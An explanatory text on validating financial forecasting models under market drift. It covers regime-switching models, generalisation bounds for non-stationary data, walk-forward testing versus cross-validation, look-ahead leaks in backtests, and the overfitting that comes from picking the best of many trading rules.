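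However, the fitted regimes can be fragile. In *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model*, Boldin (1996) applied the exact 1989 specification, which also includes past growth, to revised data. Boldin recovered the original estimates only by using the same years, 1952 to 1984, and particular starting values for the fitting algorithm. Two other solutions fitted the data better, and neither divided the years into recessions and expansions. With a longer sample, the original solution disappeared. The simpler version above does give sensible regimes on the longer record, so the weakness may lie in the fuller specification.

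Some economists doubt that regimes exist and regard a recession as a run of bad luck that we label afterwards. Hamilton objects that a downturn has dynamics of its own. For example, rising unemployment reduces spending, which causes more unemployment. The disagreement matters for forecasting because, if the label only summarises past bad luck, knowing it doesn't help predict the next quarter.

### What theory can guarantee when the market drifts

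Hoeffding's bound needs independent cases from one distribution. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, prove a bound that requires neither independence nor stationarity. Let $f(Z_t)$ be a model's loss in period $t$, and give each past period a weight $q_t$, with the weights adding up to one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class under consideration satisfies

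$$E[f(Z_{T+1}) \mid \text{history}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t f(Z_t) + \mathrm{disc}(q) + 2\alpha + M\lVert q\rVert_2\sqrt{2\ln\frac{N_\alpha}{\delta}}$$

The left side is the expected loss in the next period. The first term on the right is the weighted loss on past data. The last two terms are the estimation error, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $N_\alpha$ is roughly the number of models in the class that differ by more than $\alpha$. With equal weights on the latest $k$ periods, $\lVert q\rVert_2$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so using more periods reduces this error.

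The remaining term, $\mathrm{disc}(q)$, is the discrepancy between past and future. It is the largest amount by which any model in the class has an expected loss next period that exceeds the weighted average of its expected losses in the past. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, it is zero.

For a single fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the estimation error at 95% confidence is $2.45/\sqrt{k}$. Suppose the model predicts the market's direction correctly 53% of the time, which is 0.03 better than a coin flip. Reducing the estimation error to 0.03 takes about 6,700 daily returns, or 26 years, and the discrepancy has to stay small throughout that period.

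The discrepancy has two parts. The first is the difference between the weighted past and the latest $s$ periods. We have data from both, so we can estimate this difference by comparing each model's average loss on the two samples, with a margin for noise. The second is the difference between the latest $s$ periods and the next one. We have no data from the next period, so Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that this difference is small.

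Their formula shows how strong that assumption has to be. Suppose the probability of any event changes by at most $\gamma$ from one period to the next, which is itself an assumption about the future. The part we cannot estimate is then at most $M\gamma(s+1)/2$. With monthly data, a recent window of twelve months and a limit of one percentage point a month, this bound is 0.065, more than twice the edge of the model above.

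The discrepancy depends on what the model tries to predict, and it can be zero even when the series is not stationary. Kuznetsov and Mohri give the example of a counter on a ring of numbered positions, which moves down one step with probability $p$ and otherwise moves up one. Because the counter starts from a known position, the probability of finding it at any given position changes over time. But the probabilities of moving up or down stay the same, so the discrepancy is zero for a class of models that forecasts only the step.

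If the odds differ by position, equal weights no longer work in general. Using only past moments when the counter was in its current position brings the discrepancy back to zero, but leaves fewer observations. An investor in a crisis who studies only earlier crises faces the same trade-off.

### How much history to train on

The simplest response to change is to train on recent data only. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that this can be a mistake even after a clear break, because a short sample is noisy. Suppose an asset's average return changed by $d$ points, $a$ years ago. If we estimate the current average from those $a$ years and the $b$ years before them, the mean squared error is

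$$\frac{\sigma^2}{a+b} + \left(\frac{b\,d}{a+b}\right)^2$$

The error in an estimate of the average return combines noise with bias from obsolete data. If annual volatility is 16% and the break was four years ago, using only the four years since the break gives a typical error of 8 percentage points. Adding twelve years from before the break reduces the error to 5.5 points if the average return changed by 5 points, but raises it to 8.5 if the average changed by 10. So even an investor who knows the date of the break can do better by including outdated data. How much to include depends on the size of the break, which is hard to estimate for the reasons Merton gave.

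Later researchers averaged forecasts from several windows, or chose the window with the smallest estimated loss. According to Capponi and colleagues, this work typically assumed linear models and a simple kind of change, such as a single break. They extend the argument to flexible models such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their bound on a model's error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, also has three parts:

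- misspecification, because the class of models may be too simple to contain the true relation;
- estimation error, which grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks with more data;
- drift, measured by the largest difference between today's distribution and any distribution in the training window.

They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the error that drift causes. The proofs assume that data from different periods are independent, which is only roughly true of returns.

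Complex models need longer training windows, which reach further into the past. In one of the paper's examples, the true relation is a straight line whose slope drifts by $\eta$ each period, plus a small wave of height $w$. The best window is about $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods for a linear model and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for a flexible one. If we ignore constants and set $\eta$ to 0.0001, these windows are 100 and about 250 periods. The linear model's error is then $w^2 + 0.01$ and the flexible model's is 0.025, so the linear model does better unless the wave is higher than about 0.12. This qualifies the disputed claim that very large models forecast returns best, since the theory behind that claim assumes a stable market.

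### A test on industry portfolios

In a paper revised in August 2026, Capponi and colleagues test a procedure that chooses the model and the training window together every month. The candidates are random forests and three kinds of linear model, trained on windows ranging from one month to the whole history. The procedure sets aside a fifth of the trading days in each past month and uses them to compare the candidates in pairs.

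For each pair of models, the method chooses how many months of comparisons to use. It calculates the difference in squared error over a long period and over every shorter one. If the long and short results differ by more than noise would explain, it treats the older months as out of date and shortens the period. The winner of each pair goes on to further rounds until one model remains.

The data are daily returns on 17 industry portfolios of American shares, with 129 predictors. The records start in September 1987, and the test runs from January 1990 to November 2016. The main alternative methods choose among the same candidates but always compare them over a fixed window of 32 months, 128 months or the whole history. The table gives the out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero, averaged over the industries.

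| Method | 1990–2016 | June–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Whole history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation on 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Two-regime switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

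Over the full period, the adaptive method's R² was 14% higher than the best fixed window's. A portfolio built from its forecasts had an average monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best fixed window. In the three recessions, its ratios were 0.19, 0.57 and 0.24, compared with 0.17, 0.56 and 0.22 for the best competing method. The paper calculates a ratio from each month's daily returns and averages the results, so these figures are not comparable with the yearly ratios given earlier.

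Of the three fixed windows, the shortest had the highest R² in 1990, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in 2007–2009. A long window can help in a crisis because it contains earlier crises. The switching model did worst overall, and in 1990 it had to estimate two sets of 129 coefficients from less than three years of data.

There is little evidence that adapting helps in recessions. The three episodes cover 31 of the 323 months, and in two of them the adaptive method beat the best fixed window by only 0.002. Most of the evidence therefore comes from five months of 1990. The paper attributes that result to the oil shock after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but the gap of 0.04 between the shortest and longest windows may be due more to a single earlier month, the crash of October 1987. In June 1990 the whole history was only 33 months long, so the 32-month window left out one month, and by October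 it left out five. From July onward, the omitted months included the crash.

The advantage over the full period is more credible, since the adaptive method also did better in most of the other comparisons. But the results tables have no standard errors, and the R² depends on the benchmark. The R² falls to 0.041 overall and −0.019 in 1990 when the benchmark is the average return of the test period, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

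An R² near 0.05 is also surprisingly high for daily returns. The paper assigns each monthly predictor to every trading day of the same month. If some of those values became known only at the end of the month, leakage has raised every method's score, though it would affect the ranking less.

The paper's charge for trading is close to zero. Monthly turnover is about twelve times the portfolio's size, so a cost of 0.04% on each unit traded would come to almost 0.5% of the portfolio a month, and the paper's charge is 1/252 of that.

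The test is also pseudo-out-of-sample, because nobody in 1990 could have run this procedure with these predictors. The test data end in November 2016, years before anyone designed the method, and many of the predictors come from studies published in 2020 and 2024.

### Identical records with different futures

An adaptive method can respond to a change only after the change has affected the data. Suppose an investor borrows dollars, lends pesos at a higher interest rate and earns 0.4% a month as long as the exchange rate holds. The rate might hold permanently, or there might be a 1% chance each month of a devaluation that costs the investor 45%, which would make the average return slightly negative. The investor's record would be the same in both cases until a devaluation happened.

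Economists call this a peso problem. Mexico fixed the peso to the dollar from 1954 to 1976, and in the later years peso deposits paid more than dollar deposits. Until the devaluation of 1976, the extra interest seemed free to anyone looking only at past returns.

A clean record is some evidence of safety. In the dangerous world, the probability of ten years without a devaluation is 30%. If we began by thinking the two worlds equally likely, ten clean years should reduce our probability for the dangerous one from 50% to 23%. But the rarer the disaster, the less we learn from a clean record. If the monthly chance of a devaluation in the dangerous world were 0.2%, the same ten years would reduce our probability only to 44%.

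In a third hypothetical world, the government keeps the rate fixed for exactly ten years and abandons it the next day. The ten-year record is equally probable in this world and in the safe world, so it cannot change our opinion about which of the two we are in. Holding out the last three years does not help, because the rate is fixed in those years too, and a better algorithm does not help either. Because the data cannot reveal this part of the discrepancy, Kuznetsov and Mohri have to assume that it is small.

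### Reasons to expect a pattern to last

The same argument applies to every forecast, including the cheque reader's. All the bank's customers could change their handwriting tomorrow, and no test on old cheques can rule that out. The bank trusts the software anyway because it knows that people learn to write once and keep the habit, so their handwriting changes slowly.

Some features of markets, such as volatility clustering, have also lasted. Volatility clustering does not disappear when people know about it, but if traders know that a share will rise tomorrow, they buy it today, which removes the expected rise. Anyone who claims to have found a pattern in average returns therefore needs to explain why traders have not already removed it.

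Risk is the most common reason an extra return persists even when everyone knows about it. Shares tend to fall in recessions, when many people also lose their jobs, so investors want extra return for holding them.

Rules can also sustain a pattern. Suppose a regulation forces insurers to sell any bond whose credit rating falls below a certain level. Buyers with cash can then buy these bonds cheaply, and should be able to do so for as long as the regulation stands and cash remains scarce. If the regulator repeals the rule, the investor knows at once that the backtest no longer applies, though it might take decades to learn this from returns alone.

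It is easy to invent an explanation after seeing a good backtest, so an explanation deserves more weight when it predicts something nobody has checked yet. For example, if the bonds are cheap because a regulation forces some holders to sell, the pattern should be weak or absent in countries without that regulation.

Peso deposits may pay more interest to compensate lenders for the risk that the peso will be devalued. If so, the extra interest will probably last, but a record without a devaluation overstates what lenders earn on average.

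## Walk-forward tests and cross-validation compared

A researcher with ten years of prices must decide which days to train on and which to test on. This choice can matter more than the choice of model. On the same purely random data, one common way of dividing the days makes a model appear to forecast very well, while another correctly shows that it has no skill.

### Seven ways to divide ten years

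Suppose the data are daily and run from 2016 to 2025, about 2,520 trading days, and the model predicts a share's return over the next 20 trading days.

The simplest test is a single hold-out, where the researcher trains the model on 2016–2023 and tests it on 2024–2025. This measures how a model built at the end of 2023 would have done over the next two years. The model has plenty of training data, but the result depends on two years that may have been unusual.

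A walk-forward test repeatedly trains a model on past data and tests it on the following year. The model trains on 2016–2020 and is tested on 2021, then trains on 2016–2021 and is tested on 2022, and so on until 2025. In this expanding version, the training set grows every year. A rolling version drops the oldest year whenever it adds a new one, so the model always trains on the latest five years, which helps if older data are out of date. Both versions estimate what an investor would have earned by following the procedure and refitting the model every January. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) traces the method to Robert Pardo's work in 1992 and calls it the gold standard for testing trading strategies.

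Cross-validation drops the requirement that training data come before test data. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k parts and tests on each part in turn, using a model trained on all the others. With five contiguous parts of two years each, the test on 2018–2019 uses a model trained on 2016–2017 and 2020–2025. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation assigns each day to a part at random, so almost every test day is next to a training day. Both versions measure how well this kind of model captures relationships that held across the whole decade. An investor could not have earned the returns from these tests, because the model tested on 2018 was trained on prices from 2020.

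Purging removes training observations whose outcomes overlap with those in the test block. For example, a 20-day return that starts in the last week of 2017 runs into January 2018, so the researcher deletes it before testing on 2018–2019. An embargo removes a further stretch of training data after the test block. With 20-day returns and a 20-day embargo, the two steps remove at most 60 training days per test block, or 3% of the training data. If the model predicted yearly returns, purging alone could remove two of the eight training years. Cross-validation still measures how well the model fits the decade as a whole, but training days close to the test block inflate the score less.

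Walk-forward tests and hold-outs also need a 20-day gap before each test period. At the start of 2021, for example, nobody yet knew the 20-day returns that had begun in late December.

Combinatorial purged cross-validation holds out several blocks at once, in every possible combination. Holding out two of five blocks at a time gives ten splits. Each block is tested in four of them, so the researcher can assemble the results into four complete ten-year records, called paths. The spread between the paths indicates how much the score depends on the years used for training. But all four paths contain the same ten years of market returns, so the researcher cannot infer from their spread how the strategy would have done in a different decade.

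The table compares the seven schemes. It ignores the 20-day gap in the first three, which costs less than 1% of the data.

| Scheme | Smallest training set (share of all days) | Days tested | Most training data from after a test day (share of all days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Expanding walk-forward | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rolling walk-forward | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Shuffled 5-fold | 80% | 100% | about 80% |
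| Contiguous 5-fold | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Purged 5-fold with embargo | 78% | 100% | 78% |
| Combinatorial purged, two blocks of five | 55% | 100% | 58% |

### Li's inequality

Ideally, a test would train on most of the history, test on most of it, and never train on later data. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no scheme can do all three. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of the sample that any model in the scheme trains on, and $\beta$ the share of the sample that the scheme tests at least once. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest share of the sample that any model trains on from after one of its own test days. Then

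$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda$$

Suppose we want to train each model on at least eight of the ten years and test on five years in total. The first test day can then be no later than the start of 2021, so at most five years come before it. The model tested on that day needs at least eight years of training data, so at least three of those years must come after it.

The same counting proves the general case. If the scheme tests a share $\beta$ of $T$ days, at most $(1-\beta)T$ days can come before the earliest test day. The model tested on that day trains on at least $\alpha T$ days, so at least $(\alpha+\beta-1)T$ of its training days come after the test day. This holds for any market and any model.

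A scheme that never trains on later data therefore has $\alpha + \beta \le 1$. The single hold-out (0.8 + 0.2) and the expanding walk-forward test (0.5 + 0.5) both reach this limit. Walk-forward makes better use of the data than a hold-out with the same coverage. If both test the last five years, the hold-out trains its model on five years, while the five expanding training sets average seven. But Li shows that if a time-ordered scheme with equal test blocks tried to test every day, its training sets would average less than half the sample.

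Five-fold cross-validation has $\alpha + \beta = 1.8$, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 0.8. The model for 2016–2017 trains only on later years.

### Why distance matters

Later training data does most damage when it is close to the test day. For two observations $d$ days apart, let the coefficient $\beta_{\text{mix}}(d)$ measure how strongly everything up to the first day is related to everything from the second day onward. It is zero if they are independent. If losses lie between $-M$ and $M$, and the nearest later training day is $\delta$ days after the test day, Li proves that

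$$\left|\text{expected loss} - \text{expected loss without the leak}\right| \le 2M\,\beta_{\text{mix}}(\delta)$$

The proof replaces the later training data with a copy that has the same distribution but is independent of everything up to the test day. One can construct the copy so that it differs from the original with probability at most $\beta_{\text{mix}}(\delta)$. If the two are identical, the loss does not change. Otherwise it changes by at most $2M$.

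The bound on harm does not depend on the amount of later data. It is the same for seven years of data starting one year after the test day as for a single day at that distance. However, Li also proves that a scheme cannot keep all its later data far from the test days. If every model trains on at least 80% of the sample and some use later data, at least one training day must fall within 20% of the sample length after a test day, which is two years in our example.

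Nearby days are often related because their outcomes overlap. Even when daily returns are independent, two 20-day returns that start one day apart have a correlation of 0.95, because they share 19 of their 20 days. The correlation falls to 0.5 when they start ten days apart and to zero when they start 20 days apart.

Li simulated this case with 3,000 independent random daily returns. A model tried to predict the sum of the next 20 returns from four moving averages of past returns, which is impossible when returns are independent. The model, a one-nearest-neighbour method, found the training day with the most similar averages and copied its outcome. Li measured skill as the correlation between forecast and outcome, averaged over eight simulated data sets.

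| Scheme | Correlation (true value 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Expanding walk-forward | +0.017 | 0.015 |
| Hold-out of the last 20% | +0.044 | 0.028 |

A correlation of 0.318 would be extraordinarily high in a real market. The imaginary model in the first section, which predicted the predictable part of each day's return exactly, would have a correlation of only about 0.05.

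The false skill arises because moving averages change slowly. The training day with the most similar averages is usually an adjacent one, and its outcome shares most of its 20 days with the outcome being predicted. Contiguous five-fold cross-validation uses the same amount of later data, but only about 160 of the 3,000 days are within 20 days of a boundary between blocks.

Li then left a gap on both sides of every test day and widened it step by step:

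| Days deleted on each side | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.340 | 0.134 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.000 |

A nearest-neighbour model benefits unusually from this leak because it predicts only by copying neighbours. A linear regression with four coefficients could not memorise individual days, so shuffling would probably inflate its score much less. Real data may also need a wider gap than random returns, since volatility clusters for weeks or months. Li suggests a gap equal to the length of the predicted return plus two or three times the half-life of the data's dependence on their own past.

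### Why an embargo cannot repair a change of regime

Suppose a trading pattern is profitable while interest rates are near zero and reverses when rates rise in 2022. In five-fold cross-validation with contiguous folds, the model tested on 2022–2023 has also trained on 2024–2025. If interest rates are among its predictors, the model can learn about the reversal from those later years. An investor at the start of 2022 had only seen the pattern make money, and would have lost money by trading on it.

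Deleting a few months on each side of the test block does not help, because the remaining later data still come from the new regime. The bound above does not cover this problem either, because it only limits the harm from dependence between days. If each day's surprise is independent of the others, $\beta_{\text{mix}}$ is zero at every distance, even when the distribution changes completely in 2022. Li concludes that only tests in the walk-forward family can fully account for changes in the market.

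Yet walk-forward tests leave out regimes that occurred early in the sample, when the model was still collecting its first training data. Suppose a model's average loss in the untested years could be higher by $\Delta$ without changing anything we observe in the tested years. Li shows that, in the worst case, any estimate of the average loss over the whole period is wrong by at least $(1-\beta)\Delta/2$. This bound is $0.25\Delta$ for our walk-forward test and $0.4\Delta$ for the hold-out. Cross-validation tests the model in every regime of the decade, but it trains the model on data about those regimes that no investor had at the time.

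### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that ordinary k-fold cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values. The model's errors must be uncorrelated. Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's value from the last five, and these contain everything useful about the past. Its errors on different days are then unrelated, so having neighbouring days in the training set does not help it guess the error on a held-out day.

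A working-paper version, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2022), also reports simulations in which k-fold compared favourably with testing on later data. That result is plausible for a stable series because k-fold uses every observation for testing.

Researchers can partly check the condition with an R function by Caceres and Hyndman, which runs this kind of cross-validation and tests the model's errors for correlation over time. According to the function's documentation on Quantargo, *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a significant result means that the cross-validated errors may be too low and that researchers should not use them.

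Our model of 20-day returns fails the condition even if daily returns are completely random, because its errors on consecutive days include 19 of the same daily surprises. A model that predicts one day ahead from past returns could meet the condition, but the result also assumes that the series is stationary.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that some bias generally remains even when past data cannot predict the errors. When a researcher leaves out observation $i$ while fitting the simplest autoregressive model, $y_i = \rho y_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i$, later observations stay in the training set. The error $\varepsilon_i$ affects them through $y_i$, which is the predictor for the next observation and feeds into all later ones. The estimate of $\rho$ therefore depends on the error that the researcher meant to withhold.

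The bias can differ between candidate models, so it can lead a researcher to choose the wrong one. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but does not measure its size, and notes that it disappears as the sample grows. For long daily series, drift and overlapping outcomes are probably more serious problems.

### Comparisons on artificial and real data

*A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) tested eight validation schemes on artificial series whose behaviour changed slowly. Schnaubelt used each scheme to estimate a model's error on the first 80% of a series, then measured the actual error on the last 20%, repeating this 1,000 times for each kind of change.

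Cross-validation gave the best estimates when the series was stable. When the series drifted, walk-forward schemes often did better, especially if the change was not part of a repeating cycle. Under very strong drift, testing only on the latest block gave the least variable estimates. Schnaubelt reports that Cerqueira and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that cross-validation worked on artificial stationary series, while forward schemes did better on real ones.

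Schnaubelt also used real data on members of the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2015. Each trial drew 250 shares and a period of about five years, and the model predicted which shares would beat the day's median return. Forward schemes estimated the model's later error most accurately, and shuffled cross-validation least accurately. The difference was about 10% of the overall error estimate.

Arian, Norouzi and Seco ranked the methods differently in *Backtest overfitting in the machine learning era* (2024), which used simulated markets. According to Deep and colleagues' summary, combinatorial purged cross-validation limited overfitting best, although walk-forward remains the industry standard for realistic trading simulations.

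The two rankings are compatible because Schnaubelt asked which scheme best estimates a model's error in the next period, while Arian and colleagues asked which best protects a researcher from choosing an overfitted strategy. The advantage of the combinatorial method may also depend on the simulated market. Training on later years does little harm if the same regimes keep returning, because those years resemble years to come, but if the market changes permanently, it gives the model information that an investor could not have had.

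### Leaks in time-ordered tests

A test can keep its training and test periods in the right order and still leak future information. For example, the test for March 2021 may use a company's first-quarter profit, which the company did not publish until May. The table lists five common leaks.

| Leak | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Revised data | A backtest for 2018 uses profits that the company corrected in 2020 | Compare the data with the figures as first published |
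| Surviving stocks only | The list of shares for 2007 contains only companies that still exist | Look for companies that later failed, such as Lehman Brothers |
| Scaling on the full sample | The backtest divides a 2018 predictor by its average over 2016–2025 | Change the later data and see whether earlier predictors change |
| Unresolved outcomes | The model trains on a 20-day return that ends after the test begins | Check the end date of every training outcome, or widen the gap and see whether the score falls |
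| Impossible trade times | The model uses a day's closing price to buy at that day's opening price | Hide everything published after the assumed trade, and recalculate the profit |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, built a benchmark that measures leaks one at a time. In the clean version, the model uses information available by the close of one day and buys at the next day's opening price. Each other version changes only one rule, so the difference between its Sharpe ratio and the clean version's measures the effect of that leak. The benchmark covers 439 American and 186 Chinese shares, with a walk-forward test for each year from 2016 to 2024. Every strategy buys the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts.

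The table gives the results for American shares and five-day forecasts, after trading costs. "Centred averages" include prices from up to three days in the future. "Same-day open" means buying at the opening price based on that day's high, low, close and volume. The figures after the clean Sharpe ratio are the changes each leak causes.

| Model | Clean Sharpe ratio | Centred averages | Same-day open | Full-sample scaling | Same-day close |
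|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 20-day return | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.01 | +0.21 |
| Transformer neural network | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.38 | +0.41 |

The Chinese results show the same pattern. A fifth switch, which estimated the relations between shares partly from future returns, also had little effect in most cases. The ranking by past 20-day return does not use centred averages, so it gained nothing from them, but it gained a lot from impossible trade times.

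The two large leaks are easy to recognise. By the formula in the second section, about a week of trading would confirm a Sharpe ratio of 20, so such a backtest should make a researcher look for an error. A leak that raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.8 would be harder to notice and could do more damage. The benchmark is less informative about leaks of that size because a Sharpe ratio measured over nine years has a standard error of about 0.33. Comparing strategies over the same years reduces the noise, but a change of 0.1 or 0.2 could still be chance.

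The clean version probably contains a leak too. At least 422 of the 439 American shares have data for every day from 2010 to 2024, so the sample leaves out most companies that failed or were taken over in those years. Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully reconstruct which shares were in the index on each date. The missing companies affect both the clean and leaky versions, so they matter more for the level of the Sharpe ratios than for the differences between them.

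To check that the gains came from the leaks, Zhang and colleagues altered only the data after a given date. The clean model's forecasts did not change, but those based on centred averages did. They also replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the opening. The Sharpe ratio of the same-day-open strategy then fell by 35 in the United States and 20 in China in the 2024 test, while the clean strategy's ratio changed only slightly.

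Passing such a check does not prove that a backtest is free of leaks, because a leak may affect only dates or values that the researcher did not try. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, planted 33 leaks designed to be hard to find. A detector that compared two runs with different future data missed 18 of them. Another, which divided the data into windows in different ways and compared the results, missed all 33.

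Fonseca's alternative examines the program without running it. It records when each item became available, which may be much later than the period the item describes, and checks that no decision uses an item before it was available. It found all 33 leaks but also rejected some harmless programs because it could not inspect certain operations. Fonseca proves that no checker can certify every program if the values of some data can determine when other data become available. Ordinary backtests avoid this problem because they use fixed schedules. But the checker relies on the recorded dates, so it cannot correct a data vendor's error about when a company published its accounts.

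Nikolopoulos proposes running the whole research process on artificial data in which returns are unpredictable. If the process finds significant profits in a walk-forward test more often than chance allows, something in it is wrong. The artificial data come in several kinds, because different mistakes show up in different conditions. One kind has calm and volatile regimes, to catch strategies that profit from improper scaling. Another adds the small reversals that appear when recorded trades alternate between buyers' and sellers' prices, to catch errors in the timing of trades. The method cannot detect errors caused by revised accounts or missing companies, since the artificial market has neither.

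### What walk-forward tests cannot do

A clean walk-forward test still gives only one path through history. Deep and colleagues tested five trading rules, based on daily prices and volumes, on 100 American shares from 2015 to 2024, using 34 successive test periods of about a quarter each. The strategy earned 0.55% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.34. Lo's formula gives a standard error of about 0.34 for a record of eight and a half years, so this Sharpe ratio is less than one standard error from zero. Reliably detecting a true ratio of 0.33 would take about 72 years of data.

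The 34 periods all come from the same decade, though Deep and colleagues call them independent. The strategy lost a little in 2015–2019 and made money in the more volatile years 2020–2024, so they conclude that its signals need volatile markets. This may be right, but they are comparing only two stretches of time, and much else changed around 2020.

The first models in an expanding test also have little training data, so the average result understates how well a model trained on the whole history would do, at least if the market is stable. Complex models usually need more data, so a simple model may win the walk-forward test even though a complex one would do better with all ten years. Li recommends reporting the result for each test period alongside the size of its training set. If the results improve over time, though, the cause may be a change in the market rather than the extra data.

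Walk-forward tests can miss real patterns that are rare. Nikolopoulos simulated ten years of daily returns in which part of each large move carried over to the next day. The walk-forward test covered the last four years. When a quarter of every move beyond one standard deviation carried over, the test detected the pattern in every simulation. When the pattern followed only moves beyond three standard deviations, the test detected it in 6.5% of simulations, barely above the 5% expected by chance. With normally distributed noise, such moves happen only about three times in four years.

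Reusing a walk-forward test spoils it, as it would any other test set, even though every model still trains only on earlier data. If a strategy does badly in 2022 and the researcher then adds a rule that reduces its positions when inflation rises, rerunning the test gives only a validation score.

Li recommends separating model selection from testing. In our example, the researcher could use purged cross-validation on 2016–2022 to choose the model and its settings, then run a single time-ordered test on 2023–2025. With three years of data, the Sharpe ratio's standard error is about 0.58, so only a very good strategy would pass.

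## What happens when the best of many backtests is chosen

If a researcher tries 45 worthless trading rules on the same five years of prices, the best will show an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 1 on average. Keeping training and test periods in the right order does not prevent this, because the error comes from picking the winner after seeing the results. Statisticians have several corrections for this error, and most require a record of everything the researcher tried.

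### The best of N worthless rules

A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over $y$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. Multiplying the measured ratios of $N$ independent worthless rules by $\sqrt{y}$ therefore gives $N$ draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculate the expected value of the largest draw in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*.

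Let $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ be the value that a draw stays below with probability $p$, and let $a = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. On average one of the $N$ draws exceeds $a$, so the largest should be close to it. Let $b$ be the further distance over which the chance of exceeding falls by a factor of $e$, so that $a + b = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(Ne))$. For large $N$ the tail beyond $a$ is nearly exponential, and a single draw exceeds $a + tb$ with probability of about $e^{-t}/N$. The chance that none of the $N$ draws does so is

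$$\left(1 - \frac{e^{-t}}{N}\right)^N \approx \exp(-e^{-t})$$

Under this distribution $t$ has a mean of $\gamma \approx 0.577$, which is Euler's constant. The expected maximum is therefore $a + \gamma b$, or

$$E[\max] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{y}$ turns this back into a yearly Sharpe ratio. For 45 rules, $a$ is 2.01 and $b$ is 0.39, so the expected maximum is 2.24. With five years of data, $\sqrt{y}$ is also 2.24, so the expected yearly Sharpe ratio of the best rule is 1.

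We can also fix the ratio $S$ that we are willing to see by luck and solve for the number of years. Bailey and colleagues call the result the minimum backtest length:

$$y = \left(\frac{E[\max]}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}$$

| Independent worthless rules | Expected best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Years needed to keep the expected best at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
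| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

Even a backtest of the minimum length can make a worthless rule look good. With 45 worthless rules and five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio still exceeds 1 about 44% of the time. Bailey and colleagues therefore call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient. Someone who saw only the best rule and assumed no others had been tried would calculate a p-value of 1.3% for a ratio of 1.

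A researcher can easily run that many trials. A rule with seven on/off settings has 128 versions. If all 128 are worthless and independent, the best one-year backtest among them has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.6.

The winner among worthless rules has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero on fresh data. Bailey and colleagues argue that it is often negative. If a rule's cumulative profit tends to return to a fixed level, for instance because a popular trade becomes crowded and then reverses, the rules that gained most in the backtest will tend to lose most afterwards. They conclude that an overfitted backtest is a sign of future losses. But this depends on profits reverting. In their simulation with independent returns, the winner's later results were centred on zero.

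### Variants that resemble each other

The formula assumes independent rules, whereas researchers mostly try variations on one idea. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices as a random walk and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They tried 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss that triggers an exit, and whether the trade profits from a rise or a fall. The best rule was to buy on the eleventh business day of each month and hold for four days, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27.

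For 8,800 independent rules over four years, the formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, which is what the formula predicts for about 100 independent rules. One random walk is not enough to estimate that number reliably, but it makes sense that the rules behave like fewer than 8,800 independent ones, since holding for four days from the eleventh is almost the same trade as holding for five.

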